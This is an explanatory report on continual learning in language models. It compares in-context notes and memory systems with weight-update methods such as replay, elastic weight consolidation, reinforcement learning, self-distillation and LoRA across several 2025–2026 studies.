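The average gain was 25.4%, but the learning was uneven. Sonnet learned a lot about furniture sales and almost nothing about its poker opponents. In the disease studies, no system found the hidden structure, although the experts had judged it learnable.

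Asawa and colleagues tested five ways of carrying experience forward besides full context. A notepad requires the model to maintain its own structured notes. Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates its playbook after each problem. Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart, Codex, each keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. Not every method ran with every model. The normalised gains for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one method were:

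| Method | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – |

The results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. The best result did come from full context, and ACE did poorly for its price, with a full run costing $62.80 compared with $18.40 for the same model with full context. But Mem0 matched full context on gain, although its final scores were lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned slightly more with a notepad than without one. The best result's lead over Claude Code is also well within the margin of error, and the two are tied at 24.1% in a July 2026 copy of the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain. A more capable model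 didn't necessarily learn more, since Claude Opus 4.7 with full context gained only 19.5%.

Poker accounts for more than half of the difference between Sonnet's performance with a notepad and with full context. Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the game's basic unit of betting) when it treated each hand as if it were the first, and 115 with a notepad, nearly two thirds less. Its notes may have led it to reuse a strategy that beats an opponent who calls every bet but loses badly against an aggressive one, though the totals don't show whether this happened. In sales forecasting, by contrast, Sonnet did slightly better with the notepad than with full context.

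The examples of failure are more informative than the averages. In one, a system twice gave the latest result more weight than years of earlier evidence. It had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it cut the next five-year forecast to a flat 230 or so a year, and its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. It then concluded it had underestimated the bed, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580.

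Another system reached the fifteenth disease dataset with relevant facts from earlier studies in its notes. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the new dataset lacked the measurements that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included some of these measurements, so the system needed to combine evidence across studies. It instead treated those 28 groups as belonging to another study, gave them all the same estimate without using the facts in its notes, and scored 0.005. In the database task, systems often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

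Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into two parts, which they call stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the system has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, when the system has had feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stability, while full context and Claude Code owed most of their gains to plasticity. With GPT-5.4, full context showed almost no stability, but this is a smaller weakness than it sounds because the calculation weights each part by its share of the problems. Only five of the 120 poker hands, for example, come first after a change or at the start.

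The models in these tests came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so newer ones may well do better. Later work suggests that organising memory better also helps. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) mixed all six tasks with 97 banking problems and used software to choose, for each problem, which memory method to use and which earlier problems' notes to include. Across four models, this scored higher than using one shared history and cost 65–72% less. The result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that irrelevant lessons do harm.

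*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with ten combinations of agent software and memory over 30 simulated workdays. Every model did better with any of the memory systems than with no memory. But no system was best for every model, and adding one did not reliably improve on the memory already built into the agent software. A firm would therefore have to test memory systems with the model it uses.

### Learning from corrections in a simulated bank

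Tablan and colleagues' study, from July 2026, shows how much written lessons can help when the same kind of problem returns. One model acts as a bank's customer service agent while a second plays the customer. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find out what it is allowed to do, and it succeeds only if it leaves the bank's records in exactly the right state. It attempts all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds.

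The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between rounds. A second version learned from a verdict of right or wrong after each task. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and a comparison showing where its own had differed. Both learning versions started with an empty memory and wrote their own rules.

With Mistral Large, a model that firms can run on their own servers, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Verdicts alone raised this to 10.3%, and corrections to 17.0%, or 2.6 times the baseline. The version with corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Some of the 22 may be luck, since another four attempts without memory would probably have solved a few. But luck does not easily explain why the version with corrections solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the baseline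 stayed flat. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections, and solved 48 of the 97 tasks in the last round.

Learning from corrections was less dependable than these totals suggest. When Mistral Large solved a task with help from corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. The version that learned from verdicts alone did so 88% of the time, though it had far fewer successes to repeat.

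One objection is that the agent had already seen the answers. After a failure, it received the correct actions for that task and then attempted it again. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation with the simulated customer goes differently, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also found that the rules helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes written by Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 rose to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. The notes are therefore unlikely to be useful only to the model that wrote them, but they could still contain the answers to these particular tasks.

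The feedback was also unusually good, because a program checked every result perfectly and immediately supplied the right actions. In a real bank, a correction might arrive late or be wrong. Each version ran only once. Tablan and colleagues were also testing their own company's product, although they released their software and data for others to check.

The most important limit is that the lessons did not clearly help with unseen tasks. By the time the agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already contained lessons from most of the earlier ones. If it had learned something general about working at the bank, the learning versions should have been clearly ahead in the first round. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 5 with verdicts, compared with 6 for the baseline, and Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22 for the baseline. These differences are small enough to be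 chance. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one task were of little use on another.

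## Learning by changing the weights

Notes can help a model only through its context. Training the weights could, in principle, teach it things that nobody knows how to write down. But training also risks catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show how that happens.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

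$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A has one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 2. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the right answer. Task B also has one example, in which the inputs are 1 and 0 and the answer should be 0. The model multiplies the second weight by zero here, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has dropped from 2 to 1.

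The model didn't have to forget task A, because weights of (0, 2) solve both tasks exactly. But B's example gives no reason to raise $w_2$, so training on B alone never reaches those weights.

Replay fixes this by mixing old examples with new ones. Starting from (0, 1), a round of training on A raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 1.5). A round on B then returns $w_1$ to 0, giving (0, 1.5), so the model's output on A is now 1.5. Another round of each gives (0, 1.75). The error on A halves with each pair of rounds, and the weights approach (0, 2).

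Replay also works well in large models. In *HINT-WAM* (2026), a study of robot-control models, training on a new set of tasks cut average success on the original tasks from 96.55% to below 45%, whichever training method the researchers used. When they added replay, their own method came within 1.5% of the original model's performance. But replay requires someone to keep the old data. A firm adapting a commercial model never had the developer's training data, and it may have promised its customers that it would delete their data.

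Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. If $\theta^*$ are the weights after task A, training on task B minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\theta_k^*)^2$$

$L_B$ is the error on task B, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old task. $F_k$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities on task A are to weight $k$:

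$$F_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_k}\right)^2\right]$$

In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for A, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. If $L_B$ is half the squared error and $\lambda = 1$, the first weight stops at 0.5 and the second stays at 1. The model then outputs 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so each output is off by 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error on A but increases the error on B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 1.

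The method fails here because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so lowering one by 1 and raising the other by 1 would do no harm. The full Fisher information would capture this because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Its penalty for task A is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2)^2$, where $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$ are the changes in the two weights, and this is zero for a move to (0, 2). But a model with a trillion weights would need $10^{24}$ entries, so in practice researchers keep only the trillion entries for single weights.

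### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, or its ability to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting, because a network could remember every old task perfectly and still be unable to learn the next one. Dohare and colleagues examined the problem in *Nature* in 2024.

This can happen, for example, if the two-weight model has a common extra feature that replaces any negative output with zero. Suppose earlier training has pushed the weights to (−1, −1). The model now outputs zero for both examples, and slightly changing either weight makes no difference. Training relies on small changes that improve the output, and here there are none, so the model can never learn task A. In a large network, units can get stuck at zero in this way one at a time. A possible remedy is to assign new random weights to units that have stopped contributing.

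Protecting old knowledge can also make a network less able to learn. If more weights are meant to stay fixed after each task, later tasks have fewer left to change.

### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest way to teach a model a new skill is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce answers written by someone else. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own answers and makes the better ones more probable. The two methods minimise

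$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{expert}}[\log \pi(y\mid x)], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y\mid x)]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $A$ is how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts. Researchers call the second method on-policy because its answers come from the current model.

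In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the model at these tasks and hardly changed its scores on unrelated older tests. With supervised fine-tuning, the model improved as much only by losing older abilities.

They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

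$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. To study it, the researchers trained a small network to respond to a handwritten digit by naming a digit, and counted the answer as correct if both digits were even or both were odd. Suppose that, shown a 4, the network initially says "4" with probability 60%, "6" with 30%, "0" with 1%, and an odd digit with 9%. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score by removing the odd answers and scaling up the rest, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.09 from the original probabilities. Supervised training that happened to label every even digit "0" would reach the same score with a divergence of 4.6, about fifty times as large.

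In this small network, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The quantity that elastic weight consolidation penalises, change in the weights scaled by Fisher information, had an $R^2$ of only 0.58. For the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71.

Reinforcement learning was not essential for reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In a separate test, a model fine-tuned only on its own correct answers retained about as much as one trained with full reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which training on the model's own answers tends to do.

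Later work supports this for a single new task. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised its maths score by 14.1 percentage points and its average on seven general tests by 0.8. Supervised fine-tuning raised the maths score by 16.0 points but lowered the general average by 2.8.

### Five tasks in a row

The results are much worse when a model trains on one task after another. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already have seen older ones in pretraining, which would make those skills easier to keep. GRPO and GSPO in the table are forms of reinforcement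 learning that compare several attempts at the same problem. The first column of figures shows the average of the scores on each task immediately after the model trained on it, and the second shows the average score across all five tasks at the end.

| Method | Right after training | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
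| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, so the earlier finding holds, but more weakly. The model averaged about 34% before this training, so it did keep some of what it learned. But losing 14 points over five tasks is a bad sign for a system that is supposed to learn for years. GSPO also lowered the model's average on 11 outside tests from 59.5% to 50.9%.

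Luo and colleagues argue that the important quantity is how much the model's answers change on the old tasks. Change on the new task is a good guide only if the tasks are similar. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. This guarantee is loose. With scores between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and a tiny average divergence of 0.001, it allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points. The measurements are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues also found that change on the general tests tracked forgetting more consistently than change on maths did. Relative to how much it changed their 8-billion-weight model's predictions on maths, supervised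 fine-tuning disturbed its other predictions about six times as much as reinforcement learning did.

The method in the table's last row is related to elastic weight consolidation. After each task, it finds the weights that moved furthest, treats them as the most important to that task, and adds them to a protected list. Later training adds a penalty proportional to how far each protected weight moves. Elastic weight consolidation squares the distance, so it barely penalizes very small movements, and many of them can add up. When Luo and colleagues squared the distance in their own method, the final score fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, little better than with no protection. Their method works well over five tasks, but the protected list only grows, and the experiment doesn't show how well the model would learn its fiftieth task.

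Robot-control models fared better in *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), learning tasks one after another with little forgetting and no special method to prevent it. The training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA adapters, and removing any one of them brought catastrophic forgetting back.

### The model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, which many jobs don't supply. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets a training signal from worked examples instead. The method relies on the model already being good at in-context learning.

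Suppose the firm with the product-review database has a question from a colleague and the query that answered it correctly. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives both the question and the correct query. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for what should come next and shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

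$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the question and $c$ is the worked example. Once training is over, the student should be able to answer such questions with no example in its context. Because it trains on its own answers, and its teacher is nearly the same model, it should also stay close to where it started.

On a test of choosing the right software tool, the untrained model solved 42% of problems, while the teacher, which was given worked examples, solved all of them. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% for an untrained model with the right article in its context. On questions that depended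 only indirectly on the new facts, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, self-distillation reached 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%. A single model also learned three skills in sequence while keeping the earlier ones, although Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains.

The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak at in-context learning to be a good teacher. It did better on larger models, and its lead grew from four points at 7 billion weights to seven at 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, though nobody has shown that it continues that far.

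A model that teaches itself can also pick up bad habits. Student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had not been given a text, because their teachers had been given one. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a more serious version of this problem in a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation. Small quirks passed back and forth between teacher and student and grew stronger. Models trained this way forgot more than those trained with GRPO, and some collapsed altogether.

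How well a method works also depends on the kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a modified version of self-distillation that uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. Of the eight methods compared, it was the only one to finish a sequence of three unrelated subjects with every score at or above its starting level. But when some facts in Wikipedia changed and others didn't, this method's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO handled the changed facts better.

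A stronger teacher is not necessarily a better one. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on its own answers with guidance from a newer, more capable model, and the 7-billion-weight model got worse at both maths and the general tests. A teacher made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting model raised the student's maths score by about six points and left its general abilities almost unchanged.

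### Changing fewer weights, or changing them briefly

If damage comes from overwriting weights that other knowledge depends on, one response is to change very few weights. Sparse memory finetuning gives a model extra layers with a large memory table, and the model reads only a few of the table's rows for each input. To teach the model new material, the method trains only the rows that the model reads often for that material but not for other material. A row used mainly for facts about one company's database could then change without affecting the model's French grammar.

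*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that, on factual questions, sparse memory finetuning balanced learning and forgetting better than either LoRA or training all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found minimal forgetting, while full training severely damaged the model's maths. But the models may forget less simply because they learn less. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues rebuilt the method on a very small model. Its score on medical exam questions rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests for forgetting stayed within about a point of where they began. LoRA and full training improved the medical score more but also caused more forgetting.

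Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights because their software stored weights with limited precision, which rounded away many of the small changes. With more precise numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed just as well. This is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it naturally changes few weights.

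Training at test time updates some weights while the model is working. In the simplest version, the model receives an input $x$, takes a training step on the input itself, and answers with the new weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta;x)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the system needs no human labels because $L$ can be the model's error in predicting parts of the input. The system then discards the updated weights $\theta'$ and restores the original weights $\theta$ before the next input. Because no changes carry over between inputs, this is closer to a different kind of context than to an employee's growing experience. As expected, a method of this sort left performance roughly flat across a series of tasks in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*.

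Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed and attaches a small memory network, which changes its own weights when something surprising happens. In Nested Learning, a later Google project, some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new information needn't immediately disturb old knowledge. Transformer reports that the project's model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't include learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

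### Twenty facts, one at a time

In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights, without replaying any earlier facts.

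They then asked new questions about the first nineteen. Some required only recall, while others required the model to apply a fact. One asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and the correct answer was that it would melt. Under strict grading, an answer that gave the right melting point but didn't say whether the container would stay solid counted as wrong.

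| How the model learned each fact | Correct on the first 19 facts after the 20th |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |
| Matching a teacher on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Matching a teacher on the model's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |

The teacher in the last two rows was the same model with the new fact in its prompt, much as in self-distillation. Training on the model's own answers again helped, but plain supervised fine-tuning on varied examples worked better. On a second set of invented facts, training on varied examples scored 36.8%, compared with 2.9% for training on repeated statements.

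The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when its prompt contained the relevant fact, and 4% when it didn't. Both figures come from more lenient grading than the 46% for the trained model, so comparing 91% with 46% exaggerates the gap. It is fairer to compare strictly graded scores on only the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. On these, the trained model scored 45.6% from its weights after twenty rounds of varied examples, while the original model scored 83.3% with a fact in its prompt. Adding a single sentence to the prompt therefore still had a large advantage, though the two scores come from tests on different invented facts.

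Training also damaged unrelated abilities. Even with varied examples, the average score on 100 questions covering maths, general knowledge and following formatting instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Learning fewer than half of twenty facts does not justify that loss.

O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and found that whether it kept the first depended mostly on how it learned the later ones. It answered 44–48% of questions about the first fact correctly when the ten came as varied examples, but 8–9% when they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Variety may not fully explain the gap, because repeated statements also changed the weights more. Making successive adapters overlap less, another popular idea, didn't clearly help.

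The model's weights retained traces of the forgotten facts. After training on repeated statements, they typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given a fact's original sentence, even when the model failed every question about that fact. About 69% of the model's wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

This is strong evidence against one simple procedure, but weaker evidence against weight updates in general. The model is small, and most of the facts contradict what it had already learned, whereas few facts about a real job would. There are only 480 examples, 24 for each of the twenty facts, so replaying them would take little compute. The model reached 89% in the natural-disaster experiment, where it trained on all the facts together, so much of the difficulty may come from learning them one at a time. But an employee does learn things one at a time,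 and retraining a system on everything whenever it learns something amounts to scheduled retraining.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments give the model correct answers or reliable scores. At work, a colleague who receives a sales figure may say "thanks" whether it is right or wrong, and a mistake may be found only three months later, when nobody remembers which query produced it. *TSRL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning typically needs far more attempts than supervised fine-tuning because its feedback is sparse and delayed. Methods such as GRPO also compare several attempts at the same problem, but a salesperson can't make the same call to the same customer repeatedly.

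Misleading feedback may be worse than none. One task in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price will rise over the next 30 days. Much of the outcome depends on luck, so a sensible prediction often gets a bad score. Training with GRPO reduced accuracy on both past and future years, because the scores gave it no way to separate good reasoning from luck.

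People also need fewer examples. The analyst learns what `vrf` means by seeing it once. O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples per fact, and the supervised fine-tuning in the natural-disaster experiment used about five times as much text as the articles it was meant to teach. A strong model can write such examples itself, so computers may do the extra work instead of staff, but the model first has to identify which of the day's events are worth learning.

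Separate weights for each customer would also take up a lot of storage. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so full copies for a thousand customers would need 2,000 terabytes. Running them would be inefficient too, because a server works much more efficiently when it processes many customers' requests together with the same weights. Adapters solve most of this. Transformer compares the memory one needs to that of a short iPhone video. But each adapter is a correction to one particular base model, so when the developer releases a better model, the firm has to train its adapter again, which requires having kept the data.

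Keeping the data creates a privacy problem, and so does putting it in the weights. The firm can delete a customer's details from a file of notes in a second, but it can't be sure that further training will remove them from the weights, because much of each "forgotten" fact remained in O'Neill and colleagues' model. If firms share an update, one firm's secrets could also appear in the answers another firm gets.

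Finally, every update requires regression testing, rerunning old tests to check that nothing has broken. Someone who tested O'Neill and colleagues' model only on the newest fact would have missed most of the damage. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a benchmark on which training models on successive tasks also weakened their safety training and their ability to follow instructions. A developer can test a shared frozen model once for all customers, but if a thousand customers each had their own model updated daily, there would be a thousand models to test every day.

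### What companies offer, and a forecast for 2026

Publicly documented products update their weights in modest ways. With Google's Gemini adapters, the customer decides when to train and on what. Cursor's frequent retraining is probably the closest any well-known product comes to learning on the job, though its model does one narrow task and all users get the same updated model. Claude's weights stay fixed after release. Titans and HOPE are research designs.

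Some people at the leading companies were more optimistic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer.

For weight updates, the published evidence is against him. In July 2026 researchers were still struggling to teach a small model twenty facts in a row, and in October Xu and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how training on a model's own answers affects forgetting. In November, the robot models in *HINT-WAM* lost more than half of their original performance without replay. These are mostly small models, and a large laboratory could have something much better that it hasn't published. But a private method would hardly solve the problem for the people who use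 the products.

Douglas's forecast is more likely to come true if long contexts and good notes count. Its wording allows this, since it doesn't mention weights and "satisfying" is vague. Those methods do improve performance, but the best system in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark captured only about a quarter of the improvement available to it, and few employers would find that satisfying in a new analyst.

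## Direct comparisons of notes and weight updates

Most experiments have tested notes and weight updates separately, on different tasks and with different models, so it is hard to tell which works better. Three studies from 2026 tested both on the same tasks. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the later tasks resembled the earlier ones much more in some tests than in others.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

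*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were to fix bugs in the Python library xarray; move files and send payment requests through simulated apps; take measurements in a laboratory described in text; and repair faulty queries to a financial database. The model attempted the tasks in each environment one at a time, in five different orders.

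The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and its score was the share that succeeded. The system could learn from those attempts only after they were scored, so each score reflects what it had learned from earlier tasks. It could also learn from at least 16 more attempts, which did not count toward the score. The environment reported results, such as how many tests a solution had passed, but nobody supplied correct answers.

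To test learning from context, the researchers kept up to 75,776 tokens of verbatim transcripts from past attempts. Their best policy kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding transcripts once it reached the token limit. To test weight updates, they trained a LoRA adapter after each round of attempts using GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described in the previous section. The last column of the table shows the results of combining the two methods.

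| Environment | Tasks | No adaptation | Reinforcement learning | Best context policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bugs | 22 | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Simulated apps | 21 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Keeping transcripts added 20.6 percentage points on average, about two and a half times as much as reinforcement learning did. The researchers picked the best of four context policies after seeing the results, which inflates this gain a little, but even the worst of the four averaged 43.5%. Reinforcement learning kept up only on the database. That environment had the most tasks, so training had longer to take effect, but it also allowed only five turns per attempt, and the study can't show which mattered.

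The case for combining notes with weight updates is weaker than it looks from the averages. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context policy raised the average score by 2.2 points, but more than half of this came from one of the five task orders, and the score on the simulated apps fell. Reinforcement learning helped more reliably when the context policy also kept failed attempts and stopped when full, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8%, with a gain in every environment and every task order.

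Self-distillation did worse than reinforcement learning. On its own, it lowered the average to 27.1%, slightly below the result with no adaptation. It improved two of the context policies and harmed the other two. The comparison isn't quite even, since self-distillation learned from 48 attempts per task over three training steps, while reinforcement learning used 32 attempts over eight steps.

### Shortcuts and skipped checks

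Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted the model's actions during its attempts. With old transcripts in its context, the model soon almost never looked up documentation for the apps, because the transcripts already showed which commands to use. It also searched the xarray code and surveyed the laboratory less often. Even its successful attempts became shorter. The analyst similarly stops listing the tables in a database once she knows it.

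But the model also began to skip checks it still needed. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. The model could learn what a column means from an old transcript, but it still had to run the new query to find out whether the repair worked.

Reinforcement learning restored some of this checking and kept the number of repeated lookups low. With both methods, the model resumed querying the database before submitting, and it more often reran tests after editing code and inspected the result after changing something in an app. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each method rewards. GRPO compares 16 attempts with the same transcripts in context. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more probable. In self-distillation, the teacher is given extra information, such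 as a successful attempt, and may therefore teach the student to skip steps that the student still needs.

In one of their examples, the model had to read a $119 electricity bill and ask three roommates for equal shares, counting the payer as a fourth person. In one attempt with transcripts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. In an attempt with both methods, it divided 119 by 4, asked for $29.75 each, and read the three requests back before finishing. The model succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with transcripts alone and in all 16 with both methods.

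But checking can't be the whole explanation, because the model didn't inspect the final result in nine of those 16 successful attempts. In another example, a database task, the model always ran a query first when it had no adaptation or only reinforcement learning, and never did with transcripts alone. Every attempt failed anyway, because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions didn't mention. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their counts don't establish what caused the higher scores. Testing whether checking did would require an experiment that forces the model to check, or prevents it from checking, and compares the results.

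They also tested the components of some of the final systems separately, using one task order. One combined system solved 43.8% of the xarray bugs it had already seen. It solved 32.1% with the trained adapter but no transcripts, and 23.6% with the transcripts but the original weights. So the training had stored something useful that did not depend on the transcripts. On the simulated apps, the adapter alone did worse than the original model.

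### Returning puzzles and a budget for feedback

All of these tasks took place in an environment already familiar to the system, and some were close to repeats. For instance, the 21 app tasks were seven templates in three versions each. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separated returning tasks from unseen ones more cleanly.

The experiments used puzzles from ARC, a collection introduced by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, such as "draw diagonal lines from each coloured cell". The solver has to work out the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no professional knowledge, so a system can't do well just by recalling facts from pretraining.

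A system faces 200 grids, eight from each of 25 rules. Up to four rules are active at any time. A rule appears in a short burst, disappears, and later returns with a grid the system hasn't seen, so the system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. Half of all returns come within five grids, and the longest gap is 141 grids. Each rule has a label, which the system can use to file its notes.

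The system has 16 points to use on feedback. It can request up to eight demonstrations of a rule and give up to eight wrong answers, and each uses one point. A correct answer uses none, but failing to solve a grid uses all 16. A system that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before succeeding has therefore used 4 points, or 25% of the total.

After the 200 grids, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 grids. One uses new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other uses 100 puzzles with rules the system has never met. They compare the cost with that of the same system when its memory is wiped before every grid:

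$$\text{saving} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

$U_0$ is the average share of the budget that the system uses with its memory wiped, and $U$ is the share it uses with its memory intact, so savings are relative to the system's own starting point. The test mostly used Qwen3.5-9B again and a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash.

| System | Saving on returning puzzles | Saving on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Stored demonstrations, Qwen | 37% | −1% |
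| Stored demonstrations, GLM | 44% | −2% |
| Program library, Qwen | 65% | 3% |
| Program library, GLM | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen with its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| GLM with its own notes | 25% | 8% |
| GLM with its own notes and expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen with GLM's notes, both with expert guidance | 34% | −5% |
| Qwen with all of GLM's files in its prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen with updated weights | 57% | 29% |

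The program library is special-purpose software that prompts the model to write a short Python program for each rule, keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it when the rule returns. On returning puzzles, it cut Qwen's budget use by 65% and GLM's by 81%. Qwen's reduction was larger in absolute terms because, without memory, it used about 65% of the budget on these puzzles, while GLM used only 19%. The library therefore saved Qwen roughly 42% of the budget and GLM about 16%. On unseen puzzles, neither model's library saved enough to rule out chance, which is unsurprising because a program that draws diagonal lines doesn't help with a rule about counting.

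### Good notes that didn't build general skill

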